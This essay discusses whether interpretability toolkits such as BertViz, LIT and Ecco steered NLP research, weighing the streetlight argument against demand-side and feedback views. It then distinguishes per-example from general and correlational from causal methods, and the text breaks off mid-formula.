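# How software toolkits shaped the questions NLP interpretability researchers asked

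## The toolkits and the researchers who used them

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, this research grew quickly after about 2016, once neural networks had overtaken older methods at translation, text classification and many other tasks. The older systems were easier to debug. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) points out that when a rule-based translator made a mistake, an analyst could find the rule that misfired and the examples behind it. A neural network has no such rule, only millions of numbers set during training.

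Between about 2015 and 2022, researchers released free software packages, usually called toolkits, for examining the inside of neural networks. Nearly all of them compute and display at least one of three measures: attention weights, saliency scores and probing accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether the toolkits also changed what people in the field wanted to know.

### What a Transformer contains

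Most of the toolkits work on the Transformer, a network design from 2017 that soon dominated NLP. Google's BERT (2018) and OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) are both Transformers. The parts of a Transformer are easier to explain with an example sentence, *The keys to the cabinet are on the table.* *Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) uses the first five words of this sentence to test a model's grammar, because the verb that follows must agree with the plural *keys* even though the singular *cabinet* is closer.

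A Transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, for example, has no single token for 1564, so it represents the number as 15 followed by 64. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every vector. The vector that leaves a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. It differs from the vector that entered partly because it now includes information from other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for *keys* represents more than the word itself. It may also reflect that these keys belong to a cabinet, or that they are the subject of the sentence.

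Attention heads are small components that, for each token, mix information from the tokens in varying proportions. The standard smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads in each (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019, *ExBERT*). The larger version has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention patterns for a single sentence. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) gives this as one reason why attention in these models is hard to display. The other main part of a layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. This network often holds two thirds of a layer's parameters, according to Alammar, but pictures of attention don't show it.

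GPT-2 learned to predict the next token from the earlier ones. BERT learned to predict randomly chosen tokens that had been replaced with a mask, so a researcher can test it on the example by masking *are* and comparing the probabilities the model gives to *are* and *is*.

### Attention weights, saliency scores and probes

Suppose BERT fills the gap with *are*. The researcher wants to know how the model produced that word, and in particular whether it relied on *keys*.

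The first thing to look at is attention. Inside each head, every token has a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$ (the name has nothing to do with the keys in the example). The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into shares:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, between 0 and 1, that the head gives token $j$ when it updates token $i$. For each $i$, the weights add up to 1. The head then uses them to take a weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values. If a head gave *keys* a weight of 0.7 at the masked position and *cabinet* only 0.1 (the numbers are invented), a researcher might suspect that this head finds subjects. The model already computes all these weights when it makes a prediction,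 so the software only has to save and draw them.

A saliency score comes from a different question: if the vector for *keys* changed very slightly, how much would the model's score for *are* change? The answer is a gradient, and backpropagation, the same procedure that trains the network, delivers it for every input token at once. Alammar's toolkit Ecco uses a common variant that multiplies the gradient by the token's own vector and takes the length of the result:

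$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_1,\dots,x_n)\, x_i \rVert_2$$

In this formula, $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $f_c$ is the model's score for the chosen word. In the example, a high score for *keys* and a low one for *cabinet* would be reassuring. Other variants give somewhat different numbers. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) offers three. The simplest uses only the length of the gradient, and another, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The paper's demonstration masks the second word of a sentence about someone who rushed to the emergency room "to see her patient". BERT's top prediction is *nurse*, with a probability of 47.1%, and the saliency map highlights *her* and *emergency*. Wallace and colleagues conclude from this that BERT used the gendered pronoun.

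A probe takes more work. It tests whether BERT's hidden states contain some property, such as the fact that *keys* is plural. The researcher gathers thousands of tokens with known labels, runs the text through BERT, saves the hidden states from one layer, and trains a small separate classifier to predict each label from the hidden state. Probing accuracy is the share of unseen tokens that the classifier labels correctly. Alammar did this for parts of speech with 10,000 English tokens, using two thirds of them for training. Accuracy was 87.6% on the vectors that enter BERT's first layer, rose to 94.9% at the fifth layer and fell to 89.0% at the last. He then trained a second set of probes on random tags to check how much a probe can memorise. On the vectors that enter the first layer, the random-tag probe scored only 6.1 points lower than the real one, so Alammar treats the 87.6% as inflated.

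Attention weights and saliency scores describe one input unless somebody aggregates them, whereas a probing accuracy always summarises many.

Alammar also ran the cabinet example on a small relative of GPT-2. Ecco can show how high the model ranks *is* and *are* after each layer. *Is* ranked higher through the first five layers, and *are* overtook it only in the final one. Alammar remarks that the figure raises the question of why the earlier layers get it wrong. The toolkit's display prompted a new question, though a modest one. The interest in subject-verb agreement came from a 2016 study by Tal Linzen and colleagues, well before Ecco existed.

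### Two research communities

Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, trace the analysis of neural networks for language to the years before the deep learning revival. But NLP interpretability is young as a community with its own meetings. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date its first focused studies of linguistic structure to about 2016. Those studies were mostly of recurrent networks, which the Transformer later displaced. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and after each word updates a vector called the hidden state, which has to carry everything the network will need later. It was natural for a linguist to ask whether this vector could keep track of a plural subject across an intervening singular noun.

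The first BlackboxNLP workshop, in October 2018, brought these researchers together at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences. Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen (2019), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*, counted 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups. The four dominant themes they identified were changing the input and watching performance, decoding properties from hidden states, redesigning networks to make them easier to explain, and testing networks on simplified or formal languages. Saliency and attention maps were also well represented. Probing was common enough to have several names, among them "diagnostic classifier" and "auxiliary task". The best paper award went to a probing study by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who decoded singular and plural from a language model's hidden states, then used the probe's errors to adjust those states, which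 improved the model's own predictions. Researchers in at least one prominent study were therefore already intervening in a network as well as observing it, though a single prize is little evidence of how common that was.

The programme chairs of ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, then added a track for "Interpretability and Analysis of Models for NLP" to the main conference, which they announced in ACL 2020's *The First Call for Papers is Out!* The track accepted 29 of its 95 submissions, according to ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020). Its acceptance rate was 30.5%, compared with 22.7% for the whole conference. The track was small, with just under 3% of all submissions, although authors could also send interpretability papers to other tracks.

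The second community began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of online articles published from March 2020 to April 2021. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, which are small groups of connected components inside a network, from saliency maps, which dominated vision research and were increasingly distrusted. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which aimed to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers".

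Saphra and Wiegreffe describe this as a break with vision research but not with NLP, where people had been relating behaviour to particular heads, layers and neurons for years. Both come from NLP and write partly to remind newcomers of that earlier work, but they support their account with specifics. The mechanistic community often uses activation patching, which replaces an internal value from one run with the value from another and measures the effect on the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020, one of them led by Jesse Vig, who had published BertViz, a tool for visualising attention, in 2019.

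Culture separated the two groups. Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or even outside machine learning, and worried that advanced AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and many NLP researchers did not know about it. The groups have since drawn closer, with some friction over who discovered what.

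### Nine toolkits

The nine toolkits in the table below came from the older NLP community or from general machine learning, not from the mechanistic interpretability community. The earliest is *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a tool for recurrent networks that went online in June 2016. A user selects a phrase, and the tool finds the components of the hidden state that stay active throughout it, then searches a large corpus for other passages with the same pattern. When the selected phrase was a noun phrase, almost all the matches were noun phrases too. The builders treated such results as clues and checked this one outside the tool.

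They also published usage figures, which few toolkit papers do. The website drew about 5,600 visitors in its first week, but only about a tenth of users tried the online demonstration, and most of those used only the datasets from the introductory video. Roughly 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub after 300 days. Page views and stars measure curiosity, but they don't show how many people did research with the tool.

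Seq2Seq-Vis, released in 2018 by much the same group, is a debugger for machine translation. In its main example, the English translation of a German sentence about roads growing dark leaves out the word *dark*. The user inspects each stage of the translation in turn and finds the fault in the last one, the search for the best complete sentence, which discarded *dark* too early. The user then intervenes by clicking on *dark*, which forces the word back in and yields the correct translation.

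Vig's tool BertViz extended Llion Jones's 2017 attention visualisation to BERT and GPT-2. It added an overview of every head at once and a close-up of the query and key vectors. Hoover and colleagues built exBERT partly because they thought attention patterns were misleading on their own, so the tool shows the patterns alongside a search for similar tokens in an annotated text.

AllenNLP Interpret and Captum are mainly for saliency. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) designed Captum for any model in PyTorch, a popular programming framework for neural networks, whether the model handles text, images or both. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2022), in *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models*, sort the whole field by scope into general-purpose tools and tools for the inner workings of language models.

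*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduces LIT, which has a wider range than either. It shows saliency and attention alongside accuracy tables for a whole dataset and an editor for changing the input. In one case study, the researchers select all 56 test sentences that contain *not* and find that a sentiment model classifies every one correctly. They then delete *not* from a single review, and the prediction flips.

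Ecco runs in the notebooks that many researchers use for everyday programming, and its documentation is written for the general public as well as people closer to NLP. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) appeared just after the period in question and extended saliency to models that write text. Explaining a classifier's output takes one score per input token, but explaining a generated sentence takes a score for every pair of input and output tokens, and each new word also depends on the words the model has already written.

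| Toolkit | Year | Builders | What appears on screen | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMVis | 2016 | Strobelt and colleagues (Harvard) | Hidden-state values as lines above the text; passages with similar patterns | "Architects" who design networks and "trainers" who apply them |
| Seq2Seq-Vis | 2018 | Strobelt and colleagues (IBM, Harvard, Carnegie Mellon) | Attention between source and translation; likely next words; search tree; similar training examples | Model developers and trainers |
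| BertViz | 2019 | Vig (Palo Alto Research Center) | Lines between tokens, thicker for more attention; thumbnails of all heads; query and key values | No particular group named |
| AllenNLP Interpret | 2019 | Wallace and colleagues (Allen Institute for AI, UC Irvine) | Tokens shaded by saliency; word swaps and deletions | Practitioners and interpretability researchers |
| exBERT | 2019 | Hoover and colleagues (IBM, MIT-IBM lab, Harvard) | Attention curves; similar tokens from a corpus; charts of their grammatical labels | Researchers with hypotheses about Transformers |
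| LIT | 2020 | Tenney and colleagues (Google) | Data table, predictions, metrics, saliency, attention, input editor | Practitioners, including researchers |
| Captum | 2020 | Kokhlikyan and colleagues (Facebook) | Words in green or red according to their pull on the prediction | Developers in research and production |
| Ecco | 2021 | Alammar (Arpeggio Research) | Saliency shading; word rankings by layer; groups of active neurons | General audience and NLP specialists |
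| Inseq | 2023 | Sarti and colleagues (Groningen, Amsterdam, DFKI) | Grid of input-to-output importance, with word probabilities | Researchers on text generation, including beginners |

The people who built the toolkits were often the same people who used them. Sebastian Gehrmann is an author of four of the nine papers, and Hendrik Strobelt of three. Eric Wallace presented a method for scoring word importance at the first BlackboxNLP workshop, a year before AllenNLP Interpret. This overlap makes the toolkits' influence hard to trace, because a researcher who writes a saliency toolkit and then publishes on saliency may have been interested in saliency before writing the toolkit.

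Critics make the streetlight argument, that researchers studied what the software made easy to measure and so missed what mattered more. The rival, demand-side view is that the builders were serving questions their colleagues already had. The toolkit papers give some support to each view. Sarti and colleagues blame the neglect of text generation partly on a lack of tools for it, while the LSTMVis group designed its tool after meeting with two research groups to discuss their needs.

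## The streetlight argument and its rival

Supporters of both views accept that a toolkit makes some things easier than others. Psychologists and designers use the word "affordance" for what a thing makes possible for its user. The word needs a strict definition here because a research question can become easy for reasons unrelated to toolkits.

### What a toolkit affords

The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun "affordance". His 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances* defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting. A bench at an adult's knee height may be too high for a child, so Gibson treated an affordance as a fact about the thing and its user together. Similarly, a few lines of Python that switch off part of a network afford an experiment to a programmer but not to a linguist who has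 never programmed.

An affordance doesn't depend on what the user wants. The entry on affordances in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, uses this to distinguish an affordance from a felt pull towards some action. BertViz provided an affordance for viewing attention weights to anyone who could run it, including people with no interest in attention.

Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design and later wished he had written "perceived affordance". He points out in *Affordances and Design* that every computer screen affords touching, though only some screens respond, and that a designer can control whether the user sees that an action is possible and useful. Anyone with BERT's code and parameters could always switch off an attention head, but a user whose display shows attention as lines and has no switch for heads may never think of doing so.

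A toolkit affordance is what a piece of software makes easy to do or see, compared with what its users could do without it. This definition excludes help and limits that don't come from the toolkit. BERT's public release made every question about its insides easier to study, since most interpretability methods need direct access to a model's parameters and internal values, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Labelled data make probing easier whatever the software. Computing power also limits what researchers can do, since switching off each of the larger BERT's 384 heads in turn means running the test set 384 times.

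Reviewers also favor some kinds of work over others. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 NLP researchers. One thought that anyone who tried to break with the prevailing approach would get bad reviews. Several thought that better benchmark scores were the only results that needed no further justification.

The model's own design complicates the streetlight argument. Attention weights are easy to study partly because a Transformer computes them anyway, so BertViz accounts for only part of that ease.

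### The drunkard's search

The streetlight effect is the tendency to look for answers where looking is easy. The name comes from an old joke that the philosopher Abraham Kaplan told in a 1964 book on method in the behavioural sciences. A drunkard searches for his house key under a lamp because the light is better there, although he dropped it some way off. Kaplan thought the same habit wasted much of the field's effort. He also described a "law of the instrument", by which a small boy with a hammer will discover that everything needs pounding.

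Complaints about toolkits usually mix the two arguments. Software can make one part of a model easier to see, like the streetlight, and it can also lead a researcher to use the same method on one model after another, like the hammer. Unlike the drunkard, who knows where he dropped his key, researchers in 2019 didn't know which questions about BERT would turn out to matter. A critic who applies the joke to them therefore has to show separately that the important questions lay outside what the tools made easy to study.

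### The argument in four premises

Nobody seems to have published the whole streetlight argument for NLP interpretability, so the version below is reconstructed from different people's complaints about different parts of it.

1. Toolkits made some quantities, chiefly attention weights, saliency scores and probing accuracy, much cheaper to compute and show.
2. Because these quantities were cheap, researchers chose different questions from the ones they would otherwise have chosen.
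3. The cheap quantities mainly answer questions about single predictions, or reveal associations without testing causes.
4. General, causal questions, about how a model computes across many inputs and what happens when somebody alters it, were more valuable, and researchers neglected them as a result.

Premise 2 is the claim that the toolkits steered research, meaning that they caused researchers to pursue different questions than they would have without them. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because if it is false, the toolkits may have been easy to use and limited but harmless. Premise 3 is less precise than it looks, because probing accuracy summarises many inputs and so counts against the toolkits only because it is correlational.

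The published claims closest to premises 1 and 2 are about methods. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, regardless of its competitors' merits. Gururaja and colleagues use the term "software lottery" for something similar that several of their interviewees described. In these accounts, researchers used to write their own code or use their group's. Now they share the same few packages, so they also tend to share methods, partly because they choose what is easy to implement. This evidence comes from the recollections of 26 people, recruited partly through one another's recommendations, and concerns NLP as a whole. A researcher who picks a method because it is easy may also have picked the question for other reasons.

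In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) found that researchers outside NLP often choose LIME and SHAP, general-purpose methods that score the parts of an input by fitting a simple model around one prediction. They attribute this partly to popular, well-documented packages, and think many of these researchers choose their methods "for the wrong reason". But they infer the motive from publication patterns, which they also explain another way: people outside NLP care less about a model's internals. If so, the software met an existing demand.

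The complaint about single examples comes from *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which is mostly about image models. Leavitt and Morcos think the field relied too much on intuitions formed from individual cases, and they blame the "seductive allure of visualization": a vivid picture gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. This differs from the streetlight argument because a picture that took a month to make could be just as seductive. If they are right, making causal experiments easier to run would not be enough to attract researchers, because the results would also have to be visually appealing.

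*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) ends by saying that the community has "lost the forest for the trees". It suggests that the cause is a race for better scores on proxy benchmarks, perhaps to justify funding, and doesn't name toolkits as a possible cause.

### The demand-side view

On the demand-side view, researchers' questions came before the toolkits. Wallace and colleagues introduce AllenNLP Interpret by describing researchers and practitioners who already ask, "why did my model make this prediction?" Tenney and colleagues start from the same question and also ask, more generally, which kinds of examples a model handles badly. They offer LIT to save the days of work that people lose when they switch tools or adapt someone else's research code. Builders who think like this choose what to implement by watching what their colleagues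 already do slowly. Their software may lead to more saliency papers, but it doesn't change what people want to find out.

If causal or general work was scarce, a defender of this view looks for another explanation. Perhaps the experiments were hard to design, or the researchers had trained as linguists and cared about syntax. They may also have picked up habits from a neighbouring field. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLP researchers occasionally borrowed saliency methods from computer vision.

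Gibson's account of tools fits this view rather well. He thought people alter their surroundings to change their affordances, and one of his examples is a stairway on a steep slope. We can fairly assume that somebody wanted to climb the slope before the stairway was built.

However, the introductions to toolkit papers are weak evidence that researchers were already interested in these questions, because everyone who presents a tool has a motive to describe a need for it. Even if the interest did come first, the rival argument requires that researchers would have done the work without the toolkits. Someone willing to spend an afternoon studying attention may not be willing to spend two weeks on it.

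And a staircase, once built, affects where people climb.

### The feedback view

A compromise between the two arguments is that tools and interests reinforce each other. A few people might be curious about attention, so one of them writes a tool to display it. The tool makes attention papers quicker to write, students and reviewers come to expect attention maps, and the builder of the next toolkit includes a display as standard. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) makes a similar argument about research tools in general. It draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn to argue that new tools may make scientific revolutions possible, but the reigning paradigm shapes the tools. Its example is computer hardware, where for many years designers mostly made small improvements to one scheme, packing in more and smaller transistors that work in parallel.

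Whether the interest in attention or the software came first matters less than one might expect, because feedback between them can add many papers. Suppose that prior interest alone would have produced 100 attention papers, and that each paper leads to half of another on average by improving the software and firming up expectations. The total is then 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 200 papers. Half of them would not exist without the feedback, even though they all stem from an interest that predates the software. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real multiplier. Without some estimate of it, the feedback view is compatible with almost any history.

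Timing alone isn't enough to estimate how much toolkits influenced the research. Researchers interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described a cycle in NLP in which people rush to apply an important new method to everything, then turn to its flaws when the easy gains run out, and interpretability becomes more popular. A wave of papers about BERT's inner workings was therefore likely around 2019 and 2020 even without BertViz.

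### BERT with an ablation button

The claim that toolkits steered the field can mean that they changed researchers' methods, questions or beliefs. Each of these three claims needs different evidence.

Suppose Google had released BERT in 2018 with a button for ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a model to see what changes. The user clicks on an attention head, the software switches it off, and the screen shows how the predictions change for one sentence or a whole test set. There is no attention display, and getting the attention weights takes a week of programming. The model, datasets, computers and reviewers are the same as in reality.

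A researcher might want to know whether BERT keeps track of the plural *keys* across the singular *cabinet*. In reality she might have looked for an attention head that links *keys* to the verb, but in the imaginary case she presses the button. The software has changed her method but not her question, so a supporter of the demand-side view can accept the change. To confirm such a change in the real world, one would compare researchers who asked the same question with and without a given toolkit, for instance because they worked in different programming frameworks. If the method shifted only among those who had the toolkit, the toolkit probably caused the change. If people without it wrote their own attention code at the same rate, demand is the better explanation. A rise in attention papers after BertViz came out would be weak evidence, because BERT itself was only months old.

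It is harder to tell whether her question would change. If interests drive research, she will use the button on one sentence to find out which head made BERT predict *are*. If the software steers her, she will start to wonder which heads can be removed from BERT altogether without hurting its performance, because she can now find out with a click. Both could appear in the published record as "a paper that uses ablation", so one has to record each paper's question separately from its method. It would also help to know what the same researchers had asked before. The best evidence would come from a change in access that had nothing to do with anyone's interests, such as an update that hid an output to make a program faster. If questions changed after such an update, it would be hard to attribute the change to researchers' interests.

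Researchers' beliefs can shift even when their questions and methods stay the same, because a persuasive picture may lead them to a wrong answer to the old question. The ablation button could have misled them too. Leavitt and Morcos describe how ablation misled researchers studying image networks, where some neurons respond selectively to one class of image. When researchers switched off neurons one at a time, the selective ones seemed to matter no more than the rest. When another team switched off many together, selectivity looked mildly useful. Other neurons can compensate for a missing one, so removing a single neuron may reveal little. Ablation after training also can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training, and the networks largely managed without it. If NLP researchers had started with the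 ablation button, they might have believed for some years that attention heads hardly matter.

To show that a toolkit steered beliefs, one would want to know what researchers thought at several dates, and whether those who had seen a display were surer than those who had read the same results as numbers. A fairly cheap randomised experiment could test the second point. The existing evidence is more general. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 138 people in NLP. Of those who worked on interpretability and analysis, 77% reported that such research had changed their view of what models can and can't do, as did 65% of the others. Findings from the subfield clearly influence people's beliefs, but the survey can't separate the influence of a finding from that of the software behind it.

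### Were general, causal questions worth more?

Premise 4 makes a value judgement and a causal claim, and the value judgement has some support within NLP. When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from interpretability research, a quarter of the answers mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding. One respondent wanted less attention to "interesting individual behaviors". Mosbach and colleagues call for rigorous methods, such as causal ones, in place of correlational evidence that may be wrong. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, so this is largely the view of early-career researchers.

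General findings have also been useful in at least one case. An induction head is an attention head that works with others to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and pick out whatever came after it, so that the model can continue a repeated pattern. According to Orgad and colleagues, this discovery directly influenced the design of Mamba, a rival to the Transformer whose predecessors lacked such a mechanism. A heat map of one sentence seems unlikely to have had that influence.

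Still, the record of causal work isn't strong enough to make it the obvious choice for everyone. Orgad and colleagues, who want interpretability to be more useful, complain that many mechanistic studies look only at the prediction of a single next token, whereas real users want whole passages of text, so the streetlight argument applies to those studies too. On one benchmark, ordinary prompting and further training often controlled a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. The computer scientist David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite as a dissenter, defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. If he is right, nobody in 2019 could have ranked the questions with much confidence either.

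Correlational work may also be a sensible way to begin. Calderon and Reichart accept it when scientists are looking for hypotheses to test later in a controlled experiment. In their example, researchers studying Facebook posts interpreted a language model's internal vectors and identified boredom as a possible new risk factor for suicidal thoughts. Even Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step", though they add that it misleads as easily as it enlightens.

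The boldest defence comes from a physics blog, 4gravitons, whose post *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019) argues that scientists differ from the drunkard because they build technology. The dark area is far too large to search by groping, so they need better equipment first. Jesse Vig's move from BertViz to activation patching within about a year fits this argument well. The post grants that scientists sometimes fool themselves into solving an easy problem when they need to solve a hard one.

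Calling a correlational study a "first step" is fair if researchers follow it with causal tests; otherwise it is an excuse. Researchers did follow up on BERT's handling of syntax. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite studies from 2019 that found correlations between attention and grammatical structure, and another from the same year that established a causal link. They add that many early studies of single neurons checked their findings by intervening in the network. But Calderon and Reichart class only about one in twenty NLP interpretability papers as causal, so causal follow-up can't have been routine.

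The remaining objection is that premise 4 ignores everybody except researchers. A doctor treating a patient, or a customer whose loan application has failed, needs an explanation of one decision. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats the choice between local and global methods as dependent on the problem. Defenders of per-example explanations often mention regulators as well. Calderon and Reichart cite the "right to explanation" associated with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as a reason people affected by a decision need local answers. But regulators' own needs are different. Orgad and colleagues list system-level summaries as what policymakers and auditors want, and Calderon and Reichart give the example of a regulator who only has to check that a model performs equally well for two groups.

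This objection seriously weakens the claim that general questions are always worth more. It is a weaker defense of the toolkits than it may seem, partly because their builders mostly had researchers and developers in mind, not patients. Developers do sometimes need to know why one odd case went wrong, but a researcher who wants to understand how BERT handles grammar needs more than explanations of single cases.

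The objection does not justify relying on correlational evidence either. The customer's question is local, since it concerns a single decision, but it is also causal, because she wants to know what actually led the model to turn her down. A merely plausible explanation could be worse than none, since she may spend a year fixing the wrong thing. Calderon and Reichart hold that only causal evidence can rule this out.

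## Per-example or general, correlational or causal

The number of inputs a method examines has no bearing on whether it involves an intervention. Critics often conflate the two complaints in premise 3 of the streetlight argument, about single predictions and about untested associations, as if per-example methods must be correlational and general methods must be causal. The premise therefore has no obvious place for the loan customer's question, which asks about the cause of a single prediction.

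### One input or many

A per-example quantity is a function of one input. Call the input $x$ and the quantity $q(x)$. The attention weight that some head gives *keys* in the cabinet sentence is an example. A general quantity summarises a distribution $D$ of inputs, such as all the sentences in a corpus. Usually the summary is an average:

$$Q(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,q(x)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs drawn from $D$. Accuracy is the special case where $q(x)$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

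*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) sets a stricter standard, requiring a global explanation to reveal how a model's predictive process works independently of any particular input. An algorithm read directly off the model's weights might meet this standard, but an average over a test set wouldn't, because another test set could give a different average. Calderon and Reichart require only that a global explanation cover the whole data distribution. Their definition suits this field better, since most of its general results are averages over some collection of text, but it makes an explanation general only relative to some distribution $D$.

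A general quantity can also hide what happens in each example. Suppose removing an attention head raises the model's score for the correct verb by 2 in half the sentences and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though removing the head changes the score in every sentence.

### Watching a model or changing it

Correlational evidence comes from runs of the unaltered model. Causal evidence comes from an intervention, in which the researcher deliberately changes something and compares the outputs. Let $M(x)$ be some measure of the output, such as the score for *are* minus the score for *is*, and let $M_c(x)$ be the same measure after a change $c$. The average effect of the change is

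$$\Delta_c(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,M_c(x) - M(x)\,]$$

For a single input the average drops out, and the effect is just $M_c(x) - M(x)$.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between correlational and causal evidence using a chatbot that refuses some requests. Suppose the activations (internal values) at one layer predict its refusals accurately. That layer may cause the refusals, or an earlier layer may represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusals. The prediction would be equally accurate in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers have to overwrite the activations and see whether the refusals change. Joshi and colleagues compare this to using a magnet to tell a magnetised iron filing from an unmagnetised one that looks and weighs the same. *Certifying Interventional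 Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all causal models, observations alone don't determine what an intervention would do.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to verify claims about single cases. Joshi and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who placed questions about what would have happened in one particular instance on a separate, higher level than questions about average effects. They consider most claims about single instances very hard to verify. Mueller (2024), who also co-wrote the later Joshi paper, points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in a neural network, because researchers control every value in it. Mueller's point seems right for the comparison in the formula above, since a researcher can run the same sentence through the same network with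 and without the change, which no doctor can do with a patient. Joshi and colleagues' caution still applies to stronger claims, such as the claim that the component was the only possible route to the answer.

### The four combinations

| | Unaltered runs | Runs with a deliberate change |
|---|---|---|
| **One input** | One attention map | A HotFlip word swap; activation patching on one prompt |
| **Many inputs** | A head's attention pattern over a corpus; probing accuracy | Head ablation over a dataset |

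A single attention map is the easiest to classify. It describes one sentence and comes from a normal run of the model, with no intervention. Strictly speaking, one case can't show a correlation, so "observational" would be a better word than "correlational."

Attention weights can also support general claims when they are collected over many sentences. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested how well each of BERT's 144 attention heads identified grammatical relations. For every word in a set of newspaper sentences, they took the other word that received the most attention and checked whether the two stood in a given relation. One head linked determiners such as *the* to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, whereas always picking the next word would have scored 51.7%. The best head for linking subjects and verbs scored 58.5%, against 45.5% for the same kind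 of guess. These results are general but correlational, because the researchers measured BERT's attention without changing the model.

Probing accuracy goes in the same cell, because it summarises thousands of tokens and training the probe leaves BERT's parameters unchanged. It is arguably further from a causal measure than attention is, since it relates a hidden state to a label without using the model's output. A researcher who finds that *keys* is recognisably plural at layer 5 has learned that the information is available there, but not whether BERT uses it to choose *are*. The best paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop tested whether a model used such information by adjusting its hidden states, an intervention that belongs on the right of the table.

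HotFlip (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), one of the methods in AllenNLP Interpret, changes the text instead of the model, searching for small edits that make a classifier err. In a scathing remark about the film *Enigma*, replacing *good* with the even more positive *terrific* changed a sentiment classifier's prediction. This is causal evidence about one sentence, because only that word differed between the two versions. The swap may not have the same effect elsewhere, particularly as the method searches for cases that work. Ebrahimi and colleagues found only 41 such examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right, and that percentage is a general causal result built from per-example ones.

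Activation patching on one prompt is causal for a similar reason, although the change happens inside the model. In Mueller's example, the researcher runs "The managers" through the model and saves the activation of one component. She then runs "The manager", overwrites that component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the model's preference moves from *is* towards *are*. Which components patching locates depends heavily on the choice of the other prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a sentence about the Louvre locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates the parts that represent the language.

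Patching isn't limited to one prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, notes that researchers normally sweep across layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Calderon and Reichart accordingly class mechanistic interpretability as global. But even a large sweep covers only the kinds of prompt that researchers include.

Head ablation over a dataset is both general and causal. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off the attention heads of an English-to-French translation model one at a time and scored its translations of a whole test set. Of the 96 heads in the part of the model they examined most closely, only 8 made a statistically significant difference, and removing 4 of those 8 improved the translations. To check whether this was true only of their test set, they repeated the experiment on a different kind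 of text. The effects of removing each head correlated at above 0.5 between the two sets, which suggests that the important heads were partly the same.

### Why saliency is more than a correlation

The table leaves out saliency, which critics often call correlational. That is inaccurate. The gradient behind a saliency score is a derivative, and a derivative compares the output with and without a change. For one coordinate $x_i$ of the input vectors,

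$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e_i) - f(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

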